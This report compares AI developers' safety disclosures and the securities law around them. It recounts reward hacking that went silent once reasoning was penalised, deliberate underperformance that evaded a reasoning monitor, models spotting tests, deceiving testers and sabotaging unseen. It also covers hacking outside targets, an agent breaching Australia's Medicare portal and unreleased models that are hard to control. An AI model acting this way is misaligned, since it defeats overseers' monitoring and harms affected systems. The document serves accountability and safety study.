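Google fixes the levels in advance, but deciding whether a model has reached one takes enough judgement that two careful teams could reach different conclusions from the same test scores. In its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google looked for situations in which the model could give "meaningful uplift" to someone planning severe harm. It drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's opinions, and acknowledged that its estimates of harm were highly uncertain because there is little past data.

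Google says less about training. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promised more information about the training dataset than earlier cards had given, but Google had left some direct questions unanswered earlier that year. When the transparency index asked each company for the five largest sources of training data from its own products, Google replied with a general description of its dataset, and Stanford CRFM gave it a score of zero. Many people would like an answer, given how much Google knows about its users through Search, Gmail and YouTube.

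Google also withheld the amount of computing power it had used. In its response to the index, Google said the figure would help competitors. That reason applies equally to every other developer, but some of them publish the figure for at least some models.

Google has disclosed more about Gemma, its family of small models that anyone can download. In July 2026 it published its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Gemma 4, under the name of its Irish subsidiary and in a format that EU law prescribes. Google also publishes a yearly report on responsible AI. In the latest, Google (2026) describes its general methods, such as training models to follow its content policies and adding filters that catch harmful material. The report covers all of Google's AI products, so it is of little help to readers interested in a particular model.

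### A training mistake that Google chose to publish

Some of Google's most interesting disclosures about Argon concern problems in training. Developers train models partly by having them attempt tasks, scoring the results, and reinforcing whatever scored well. Sometimes a model finds a shortcut that earns the score without doing the task, such as rewriting the test its program was supposed to pass. Researchers call this reward hacking. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the shortcut often appears there, which makes it fairly easy for developers to catch.

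Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures from the full report. Over the course of the run:

- Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning.
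- Features of its solutions that are typical of hacking became 26 percent more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

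The result is unflattering, and it is useful to other developers, who could easily make the same mistake. Publishing it did Google little harm, though, because the run was small and did not contribute to any product. The result also supports Google's existing policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. The figures don't measure how often Argon itself silently takes shortcuts.

Dragan and Popa also admit that Argon itself tried, in rare cases during training, to game its grading, although it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. This was probably the more awkward admission for a company that sells access to Argon.

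Cheng reports that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, is better at this than any other current model. This is another reason to be careful with evidence from written reasoning. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the test for it did not exist yet. A model card that is complete at launch can therefore become incomplete later through no fault of the developer.

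Any caution that listed companies feel about shareholder lawsuits did not prevent these disclosures, but outsiders cannot know what else Google might have published if it were private.

### Meta before and after Muse Spark

Until 2026, Meta's main claim to openness was that anyone could download its Llama models. This is called releasing open weights, where the weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Outsiders could run Llama on their own computers and test it without asking Meta.

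Meta published less in writing. In its model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, it reported that it had trained the two models on about 40 trillion and 22 trillion tokens (fragments of words), using a total of 7.38 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. The training data included public posts on Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with Meta's assistant. Meta named the areas of dangerous capability it had examined, including weapons and cyberattacks, but gave its conclusions without scores. It also published no technical report, as the transparency index noted.

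That release also damaged trust in Meta's test results. Critics accused Meta of manipulating them, and a former Meta executive publicly denied that the company had trained its models on the test questions (Fortune, 2026). A fuller report on how Meta ran its tests would have made the dispute easier to settle.

Meta then reorganised its AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division released its first model, Muse Spark, as a proprietary model on 8 April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta announced a stricter safety framework and a safety report on Muse Spark the same day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

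Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework replaces one from February 2025 that covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta now also assesses loss of control. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes Meta's tests in all three areas and the evidence that informed its decision to launch. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable.

Meta published a second report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer and uses several copies of the model at once. This was worthwhile because such methods can make a model considerably more capable without further training. Meta concluded that this version "retains the same risk thresholds" as the original. However, the AI Safety Index panel found, on evidence up to June 2026, that Meta had not disclosed its thresholds, and Meta does not seem to have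 given a reason. If the panel is right, outsiders can learn that both versions fall on the same side of a threshold, but not what the threshold is.

Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July, with an evaluation report of more than 110 pages. In it Meta covers unusual subjects, such as whether the model's actions match its stated beliefs and whether it admits to earlier misbehaviour. Meta also interviewed the model about its training, before release and while it was in use. The model's answers are weak evidence about its training, because a model can be mistaken about how its developer made it.

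The appendices may be more useful, because in them Meta describes its test setup, the number of samples and the margins of error. Without these details, it is hard to tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to chance. Meta had good reason to include them, given the argument over Llama 4.

Meta has also been more open about outside testing. When it announced Muse Spark, it named Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and disclosed Apollo's finding that the model recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. This is another unflattering result that a listed company volunteered. It weakens Meta's own reassuring results, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual.

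Other outside involvement was less independent. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Scale AI developed PropensityBench, one of the safety tests Meta used, but Meta's own scientists ran it, according to the university's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*. Using someone else's test prevents a company from designing an easy one, but the result is still not independently checked.

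### Did moving away from open weights change what Meta discloses?

Once Meta stopped releasing the weights of its best model, it published much more about risks but less about how it built the model. It gave the hours of computing time for Llama 4, but for Muse Spark it said only that the model could match Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power. People can also no longer download the model to study its design.

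Closing the weights may have contributed to this for two reasons. First, a company that sells access to a secret model has more to lose by describing how it works. Second, a company that keeps control of a model can make safety claims that would not hold for a downloadable one. Meta judged the risk of Muse Spark acceptable for its "deployment within Meta AI", the company's own assistant, where it can add filters, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Someone who downloaded the weights could remove most of those protections. Zuckerberg has said the Muse family will include new open models, for which Meta would need a different and harder safety argument.

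But by then Meta also had new people in charge of its AI work, its models had become more capable, and legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and the EU. Any of these changes could have led to longer safety reports even if Meta had kept releasing weights. Some of Microsoft's open-weight models have detailed documents, so releasing weights does not rule them out.

I think new leadership and new laws probably explain most of the extra information about risks, and the move to a proprietary model probably explains most of the secrecy about how Meta built it. Meta's listing status did not change during this period, so it cannot explain either change.

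### Microsoft's own models and the models it sells

Microsoft is unusual because its best-known AI products run largely on other companies' models. It sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and uses them in its Copilot assistants. OpenAI publishes the safety test results for those models in its system cards. Microsoft adds "transparency notes", which explain what a service is for, where it tends to fail and what filters Microsoft has put around it. These notes help businesses decide whether to buy the service, but they do not explain how OpenAI trained the model, and it would be wrong to credit Microsoft with OpenAI's disclosures.

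The small models in the Phi series, which anyone can download, are the best documented of the models that Microsoft trains itself. In its December 2024 technical report on Phi-4, Microsoft gave the proportions of the model's training data: 40 percent synthetic text, 30 percent web pages and rewritten web pages, 20 percent code, and 10 percent books and other acquired material. It also disclosed that training took 21 days on 1,920 H100 chips. This is far more than Google discloses about Gemini.

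Microsoft also reported that its AI Red Team spent two weeks trying to elicit risky behaviour from Phi-4. The team found several kinds, which Microsoft then tried to remove with more training. Microsoft calls the team independent. It may well be independent of the people who built the model, but its members work for Microsoft, so this was not a third-party evaluation.

Phi-4 is much too small to be a frontier model. Microsoft's first attempt at a large general-purpose model of its own was MAI-1-preview, which it opened to public testing in August 2025. In a short blog post announcing the model, Microsoft wrote that it had used about 15,000 H100 chips for training, but gave no duration or other training figures. The post did not list the data sources or include any safety test results, and it did not explain these omissions.

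This model was a preview, less capable than the leading models of the time and more than a year older than Argon. Microsoft may have documented its later models better. But it had published far more about Phi-4, a much less powerful model, eight months earlier.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI partly explains why it began reporting on its own frontier models so late. Until the two companies revised it in October 2025, the contract restricted Microsoft's freedom to build the most advanced systems by itself, so for several years Microsoft had no frontier model of its own to report on.

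### Microsoft's framework, annual report and draft code

Microsoft's safety framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, dates from February 2025. It covers three dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and advanced autonomy, including the ability to do AI research. Microsoft first gives its most capable models general tests of skills such as reasoning and programming. If a model does well enough, Microsoft examines it more closely and rates its risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical.

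This saves effort on weak models. It also assumes that any model that is dangerous in one specialised area will also do well on general tests, which seems mostly right but could fail for a model trained heavily on, say, biology. The framework defines the four levels in words, and senior executives decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. The announcement of MAI-1-preview did not include the model's results from either stage, so outsiders could not tell from it whether Microsoft had followed the framework.

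Since 2024 Microsoft has also published an annual Responsible AI Transparency Report. It mostly describes procedures: who reviews new products, which tools engineers use, and how Microsoft trains its staff. In the first edition, Microsoft reported that staff had submitted about 300 cases in 2023 to the team that reviews sensitive uses of AI, so the procedure is probably more than a formality. Readers would learn more from knowing how many of those projects Microsoft had stopped or changed.

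Microsoft published the newest of these documents, a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, in September 2026. THE Journal (2026) described it in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The code is for Microsoft's own models and ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down. If it cannot complete a task within the rules, it must fail the task rather than look for a way around them.

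Without a published code for how a model should behave, outsiders often cannot tell whether a strange action was a fault or something the developer intended. Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta had published one when the AI Safety Index collected its evidence in mid-2026. Microsoft is therefore ahead of them on this point, although both publish more test results.

For now the code shows only what Microsoft intends. The company had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. To find out whether the code works, outsiders will need test results showing how often Microsoft's models break it, particularly the rule about failing a task. That rule conflicts with much ordinary training, which rewards models for completing tasks.

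### How far the three companies differ

The three companies differ most in what they publish about tests for dangerous capabilities. Google and Meta publish long reports on these tests, while Microsoft released MAI-1-preview without publishing any results. Google has published its thresholds and Meta apparently has not, although Meta was more open about who tested its model. Microsoft has given the most detail about training data, but only for a small model.

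The three companies are more alike in what they disclose about training. Each has disclosed more about how it built models that anyone can download than about its best proprietary ones. Google published a summary of the data behind Gemma 4, Meta gave the computing time for Llama 4, and Microsoft gave the proportions of the data in Phi-4. This is more likely because companies guard whatever earns them the most money, which private companies would also do, than because the three are listed.

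The table gives the answers to the six questions, along with one figure each company published and one fact it withheld. Microsoft's column describes an older model than the other two do.

| | Google: Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | Meta: Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 (April and July 2026) | Microsoft: MAI-1-preview (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does a report appear with each release?** | Safety report up to 13 days after vetted users got access | Separate reports on both models and on the longer-reasoning version | Short announcement only |
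| **Training data and computing power** | Data described generally for earlier Gemini models; computing power withheld | Computing power given only in comparison with Llama 4 | Number of chips given, but no data sources |
| **Dangerous capabilities tested** | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | No results in the announcement |
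| **Outside testers named?** | Report covers outside tests; testers of Gemini 3 Pro were unnamed | Yes, Apollo Research for Muse Spark | None in the announcement |
| **Risk thresholds stated?** | Yes, in words | Not disclosed, according to the AI Safety Index | Yes, in words, in the company's framework |
| **Incidents and unreleased models** | Reports a training mistake in a run that was not part of any product | Interviews with the model while in use | None in the announcement |
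| **One published figure** | Share of shortcuts taken silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4% in that run | 7.38 million chip-hours, for the older Llama 4 | About 15,000 chips |
| **One fact withheld, and the reason** | Computing power for Gemini 2.5, because it could help competitors | Risk thresholds; no reason found | Safety test results; no reason given |

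## What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publish about their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have generally published more about dangerous capabilities than Google, Meta or Microsoft, and xAI has published less than Google or Meta. OpenAI is still private, so all its documents are evidence about a private company. Anthropic's documents are safest to use as such evidence up to its public S-1 in October 2026, and xAI's count as such evidence up to June 2026.

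### When OpenAI's reports appear, and what they leave out

OpenAI released its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same date. The previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and its card both came out on 3 September. OpenAI also documents smaller models. It added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September and published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra in October.

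OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a dated list of the changes OpenAI made after publication. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that the lack of failures in its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend, did not prove the model reliable elsewhere. It later corrected some health scores because it had set up the test wrongly. The list lets people who read the card on launch day learn of these changes.

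OpenAI discloses very little about training. In the section on GPT-6 Astra's data, it wrote that it had used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. It did not name any kind of source or say how much computing power it used. OpenAI had disclosed more in December 2025, when its *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, on GPT-5.2, named three kinds of source: public web pages, material from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Even that list was too general for publishers to tell whether OpenAI had used their archives. OpenAI did not explain why it gave a shorter description for GPT-6 Astra.

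### How OpenAI decides that a model is dangerous

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three capabilities: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (the ability to do AI research). Each has two risk thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or can do all the engineering without a human.

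These definitions are in words, but OpenAI also publishes a numerical guide for many of its tests. The table shows the four tests it used for the High threshold in biology. For three of them, the guide is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the other, a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

| Test | OpenAI's guide | GPT-6 Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
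|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column matters because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal can hide whether a model could have answered correctly. The model passed the guide for hands-on knowledge only because OpenAI cautiously counted refusals on about 16 of the 60 questions as correct answers. OpenAI therefore reported that the model had passed three of the four guides. It treated the model as High but admitted that two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful, and that laboratory studies with people might change its conclusion.

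GPT-6 Astra did not pass any of the four guides for the Critical threshold in biology. OpenAI called three of those guides difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also explained that it was retiring an older test because some early versions of the model had worked out the number of right answers from a label that the testers had left in the software.

OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. When OpenAI's own experts asked the model to break into a widely used browser and an operating system without expert guidance, it succeeded with both. Irregular, a security company, had more mixed results. The model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. OpenAI therefore rated the model as more dangerous than Irregular's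 results alone would suggest. A company that wanted to avoid the stricter safeguards could have emphasised Irregular's results instead.

Reaching a threshold did not stop either release. The framework requires stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether they are sufficient after hearing from an internal advisory group. The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. Outsiders can judge the decision only in part, because OpenAI publishes only a summary of its Safeguards Report. OpenAI says the full report contains details that could help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold some passages, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the report contains such details.

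*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's decisions that two of its newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. OpenAI decided that Astra also reached High in AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes OpenAI, praised it for plainly admitting Astra's self-improvement rating.

### What outside testers added

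OpenAI named five outside testers in the GPT-6 Astra card: Irregular, Apollo Research, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the security company Gray Swan and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Several of the testers' findings were less reassuring than OpenAI's own.

OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4 percent of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI ran a similar test in a simulation where the model appeared to have internet access by accident. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 attempts, or 12 percent. It did so in two of 500 attempts when AISI stated more clearly that the internet was off limits.

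The model's zero on OpenAI's test evidently did not carry over to AISI's fairly similar test. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's result might have concluded that the problem was solved. AISI's result does not prove that the model would attack real projects, because the model often suspected that it was in a simulation.

Apollo had only three days to test the model, with the fullest access on two of them. The model mentioned being tested in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rate of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence either way. OpenAI included this assessment in the card, although it weakens the reported result.

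SecureBio had more time to test the next model. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It tested an early version with OpenAI's external filters switched off and found that the model itself rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time. Versions with all the safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users probably never had access to a model that answered these requests. SecureBio published its own account, with dates, two weeks after the release, which shows the value of naming testers.

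### A result that weakens OpenAI's other results

OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by having another model read what its models write while they reason. To test whether GPT-6 Astra could get past such a monitor, OpenAI told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. The monitor caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

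The model did this because OpenAI told it to, so the finding is not evidence that it would do so unprompted. The finding still matters for the biology tests, because OpenAI rated the model below Critical on the basis of low scores, and a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the finding, which makes every reassuring low score in the card somewhat less reliable.

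OpenAI also wrote that it would not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned. OpenAI did not state the limit in the September card. Two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI said was better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Readers of the September card could not work out how close the new model came to the unstated limit.

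### OpenAI's incident reports and the Medicare breach

OpenAI also publishes reports of cases in which its agents misbehaved. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or using websites. Fortune, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), counted 19 cases by 16 October, mostly from May or June. OpenAI published a separate technical report on the attack on Hugging Face, which involved models older than GPT-6 Astra, and used it to design new tests. It also described its internal changes, including monitoring every task in which an Astra model uses tools and pausing work that did not meet the new rules.

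None of the three listed companies has a comparable public series of incident reports. But the count of 19 is weak evidence of how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because OpenAI decides which cases to publish and a company that looks harder will find more.

The reports can also come late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The operator of a breached system needs to know quickly so that it can check what the intruder saw and close the gap, so a detailed public account months later is much less useful to it than to researchers.

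OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, includes a section on incident response and disclosure. The Medicare case suggests that the most important part of any such policy is a deadline for telling the people affected.

### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes system cards often, and they are longer than OpenAI's were a year or two ago. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out with the models on 9 June and runs to 319 pages. Cards for Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Their length makes them hard for non-specialists to read in full, and many people rely on bloggers' summaries.

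Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions explains that Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Because one card covers both, readers can see that the public version's limits come from removable safeguards and that the underlying model is as capable as Mythos.

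Anthropic lists its corrections, as OpenAI does. Two days after releasing Fable 5, it changed the safeguards that apply when someone asks the model for help developing advanced language models. According to a copy of Anthropic's list of changes, the system now switches to an Opus model for such requests. Anthropic also deleted a footnote about how models with the earlier safeguards behaved, and recorded the deletion.

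According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), the Fable 5 card describes a sabotage test in which a monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught every attempt, but 9.2 percent of attempts went undetected if the model stopped narrating what it was doing. Anthropic evidently depends on written reasoning much as OpenAI does. The two companies' figures come from different tests, so they don't show whose model is easier to monitor.

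Anthropic assesses some models by comparing them with earlier ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Anthropic found no new concerning alignment properties. Relying on the comparison avoids repeating months of work, but a mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

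Anthropic has also published unwelcome findings by outsiders. In its May 2025 system card for Claude 4, it disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived its testers so often. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it. The company also reports on misuse by customers. In November 2025, it described how a group that it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations.

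On training data, Anthropic's position is closer to OpenAI's, since it disclosed little about Claude 4 beyond the kinds of source it had used.

### Anthropic's risk reports and who reviews them

Besides its system cards, Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that the overall risk from its models is acceptable, given the safeguards and how people use them. It published a pilot report in October 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. In February 2026 it made the reports a regular part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and promised a new one every three to six months. Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* called the August 2026 report "highly relevant" to understanding the September system card.

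Anthropic removes some passages from the public versions of its reports, which the framework allows in order to protect public safety, privacy and commercial secrets, or to comply with the law. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the pilot report with access to material withheld from the public. It broadly agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of sabotage was very low, but criticised parts of the argument. METR also reviewed the August 2026 report and published its opinion in November.

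This arrangement partly solves the problem that OpenAI's Safeguards Report leaves unsolved. If an outsider has read the removed passages and can publish an opinion, readers have some protection against a company that cites security to hide bad news. But Anthropic chooses its reviewers, and the framework requires an outside review only in some circumstances.

The framework sets qualitative thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and models with the opportunity to commit serious sabotage. In the same February revision, Anthropic separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promised to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic thus began to disclose more about risk while promising less about how it would respond.

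### xAI's late report and its unusual threshold

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without any safety report. Researchers at two competitors criticised it publicly within days. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless, while conceding that other companies' practices had problems too. Both worked for competitors, but the fact they complained about was easy to check.

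xAI published the model card for Grok 4 on 20 August 2025, six weeks after releasing the model. Google had taken half as long with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the same day, xAI published the final version of its safety framework, having missed its own deadline in May. It released its next model, Grok 4.1, with a model card on 17 November 2025.

xAI's cards are short, but they answer one question better than OpenAI's recent ones do. In the Grok 4 card, xAI named public web data, data from third parties, data from users and contractors, and data it had generated itself. This is only a sentence or so, however, and xAI did not give the total computing power.

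xAI's model cards include results on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, mostly from tests that other people designed and xAI ran itself. xAI does much less than OpenAI and Anthropic to explain what a score means for someone who might try to build a weapon.

xAI's framework of August 2025 has a threshold that is more precise than those of most other developers. To limit the risk of losing control of a model, xAI said it would keep the model's rate of dishonesty below one in two on MASK. This public test measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs when something in the conversation puts pressure on it to lie. Grok 4 was dishonest in 43 percent of cases. Grok 4.1, in the version that reasons before answering, was dishonest in 49 percent, so it came within a point of the limit.

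Anyone can check whether xAI kept to this threshold, which is not true of a phrase such as "meaningful help". But the threshold is poor because it would allow a model to lie almost half the time under pressure. A model quite capable of escaping human control could also pass, since the test does not measure that ability. The AI Safety Index panel had also found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its releases.

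xAI has been quicker to explain some public failures. In July 2025, shortly before it released Grok 4, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network. Within days xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update to the instructions around the model. It had started publishing Grok's standing instructions that May, after another embarrassing incident. Millions of people could see these failures on X, so xAI had little chance of keeping them quiet. The explanations therefore reveal little about whether it would disclose a problem that only its own staff had noticed.

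### Models that the companies have not released

Outsiders know least about the models that companies use only internally. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

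OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. In their responses, neither company disclosed how capable its models are or which tests they failed. The sources are anonymous, and employees who worry about safety may be more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, two dozen is a large number of sources, and neither company contradicted the main point.

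The article appeared five days after Anthropic became a listed company. The debates Mills described had almost certainly started before the listing, so the article is mostly evidence about what two private companies had left unpublished.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed some information about internal use before then. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI described a period of restricted internal use and an alignment test that a model must pass before wider use inside the company. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organisations. But both companies mostly wrote about models after people outside the company could use them. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first "externally released" model to reach High in AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached that level earlier.

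Delaying a report until a model's release matters most when the model could speed up AI research. Such a model can have large effects without ever going on sale, and a report published on release day would come too late for anyone outside the company to react. xAI has disclosed even less about its internal models, and its model cards cover those it has released.

### How far the three differed while they were private

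xAI differs from OpenAI and Anthropic in what it publishes about safety at least as much as Microsoft differs from Google. In May 2025, Anthropic published an outside tester's advice against releasing an early version of one of its models. Less than two months later, xAI released its best model without a safety report. Both companies were private, and no securities law required either to publish anything about safety, so private companies can evidently publish a great deal or almost nothing.

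OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports resemble each other much more than they resemble xAI's. This similarity is weaker evidence about private companies in general than it seems, because it may come from the two companies' shared history. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the two companies compete for the same researchers and have used some of the same outside testers. xAI started later, under an owner with other priorities, and had fewer people working on safety.

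The three private companies all keep their training methods confidential, as Google and Meta do for their best models. The three differ most on risk tests, outside testers and incidents. Like the table for Google, Meta and Microsoft, this one covers the six questions, then gives one figure each company published and one fact it withheld. xAI's column describes an older model than the other two columns do.

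| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (September and November 2026) | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 (June and September 2026) | xAI: Grok 4.1 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does a report appear with each release?** | Yes, on the same day, with additions for smaller models | Yes, with a separate card for Claude Opus 5 | Yes, but six weeks late for Grok 4 |
| **Training data and computing power** | No kinds of source named for GPT-6 Astra; no computing power | Kinds of source named for Claude 4; computing power withheld | Kinds of source named for Grok 4; no total for computing power |
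| **Dangerous capabilities tested** | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, automated research, sabotage | Biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, dishonesty |
| **Outside testers named?** | Yes, five for GPT-6 Astra | Yes for Claude 4; METR reviewed the August 2026 risk report | Mostly xAI's own runs of other people's tests |
| **Risk thresholds stated?** | Yes, in words, with numerical guides for many tests | Yes, in words | Yes, partly in numbers |
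| **Incidents and unreleased models** | 19 incidents by 16 October 2026; some account of internal use | Reports on misuse; a card for a model with restricted access | Explanations of some public failures; little on internal models |
| **One published figure** | Monitor caught under 11% of answers that GPT-6 Astra got wrong on purpose | 9.2% of sabotage went undetected when Fable 5 stopped narrating | Dishonest in 49% of cases on MASK |
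| **One fact withheld, and the reason** | Full Safeguards Report, because parts could help attackers | Details of training data, as proprietary | Total computing power; no reason found |

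## What securities law makes a listed company disclose

Securities law requires a listed company to report regularly to investors, and makes it easier for investors to sue if the company misleads them. It does not require any of the six companies to publish a system card or a safety framework. Companies can include a lot about AI safety in their reports to investors, but Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft include very little, probably because they mainly have to report material facts, and few safety facts are material to companies of their size.

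### The reports a listed company must file

Two parts of the 10-K could reveal safety problems. Under risk factors, a company must describe the material risks of owning its shares, and SEC rules discourage generic warnings that any company could give. Under legal proceedings, it must describe important pending lawsuits, but it can usually leave out a claim for damages of up to 10 percent of its current assets (cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within a year). A company with $150 billion of current assets could leave out a $15 billion claim. Accounting rules partly make up for this by requiring the company to describe, in the notes to its accounts, any material loss that is reasonably possible.

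After each of the other three quarters, the company files a shorter report, the 10-Q. The company only has to report material changes to its risk factors, but some companies reprint the whole list. In Meta's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, the risk factors take up about 37 of 96 pages. In Microsoft's report for the same quarter (2026), they take up about 16 pages. Reprinting keeps the list complete but makes a new warning hard to find.

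A listed company must report some events on a form called the 8-K, usually within four business days, without waiting for its next quarterly report. These events include a change of chief executive, a bankruptcy and a large acquisition. Companies also use the form to report their results, as Meta (2026) did on 28 January.

Since December 2023 the list of events has included material cybersecurity incidents. The four days start when the company decides that an incident is material. This rule could well apply if someone stole the weights of a listed company's best model. It would probably not apply if the company's own agent broke into someone else's computers, as OpenAI's did with the Australian Medicare portal, because the SEC's definition concerns harm to the company's own systems and data. The list does not include a model reaching a risk threshold or evading its monitors.

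### Liability for false statements and for silence

Investors who think a company has deceived them usually sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5. The rule prohibits false statements of material fact and half-truths, where leaving out a material fact makes the company's statements misleading. Investors must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result. The rule can apply to blog posts and system cards as well as SEC filings.

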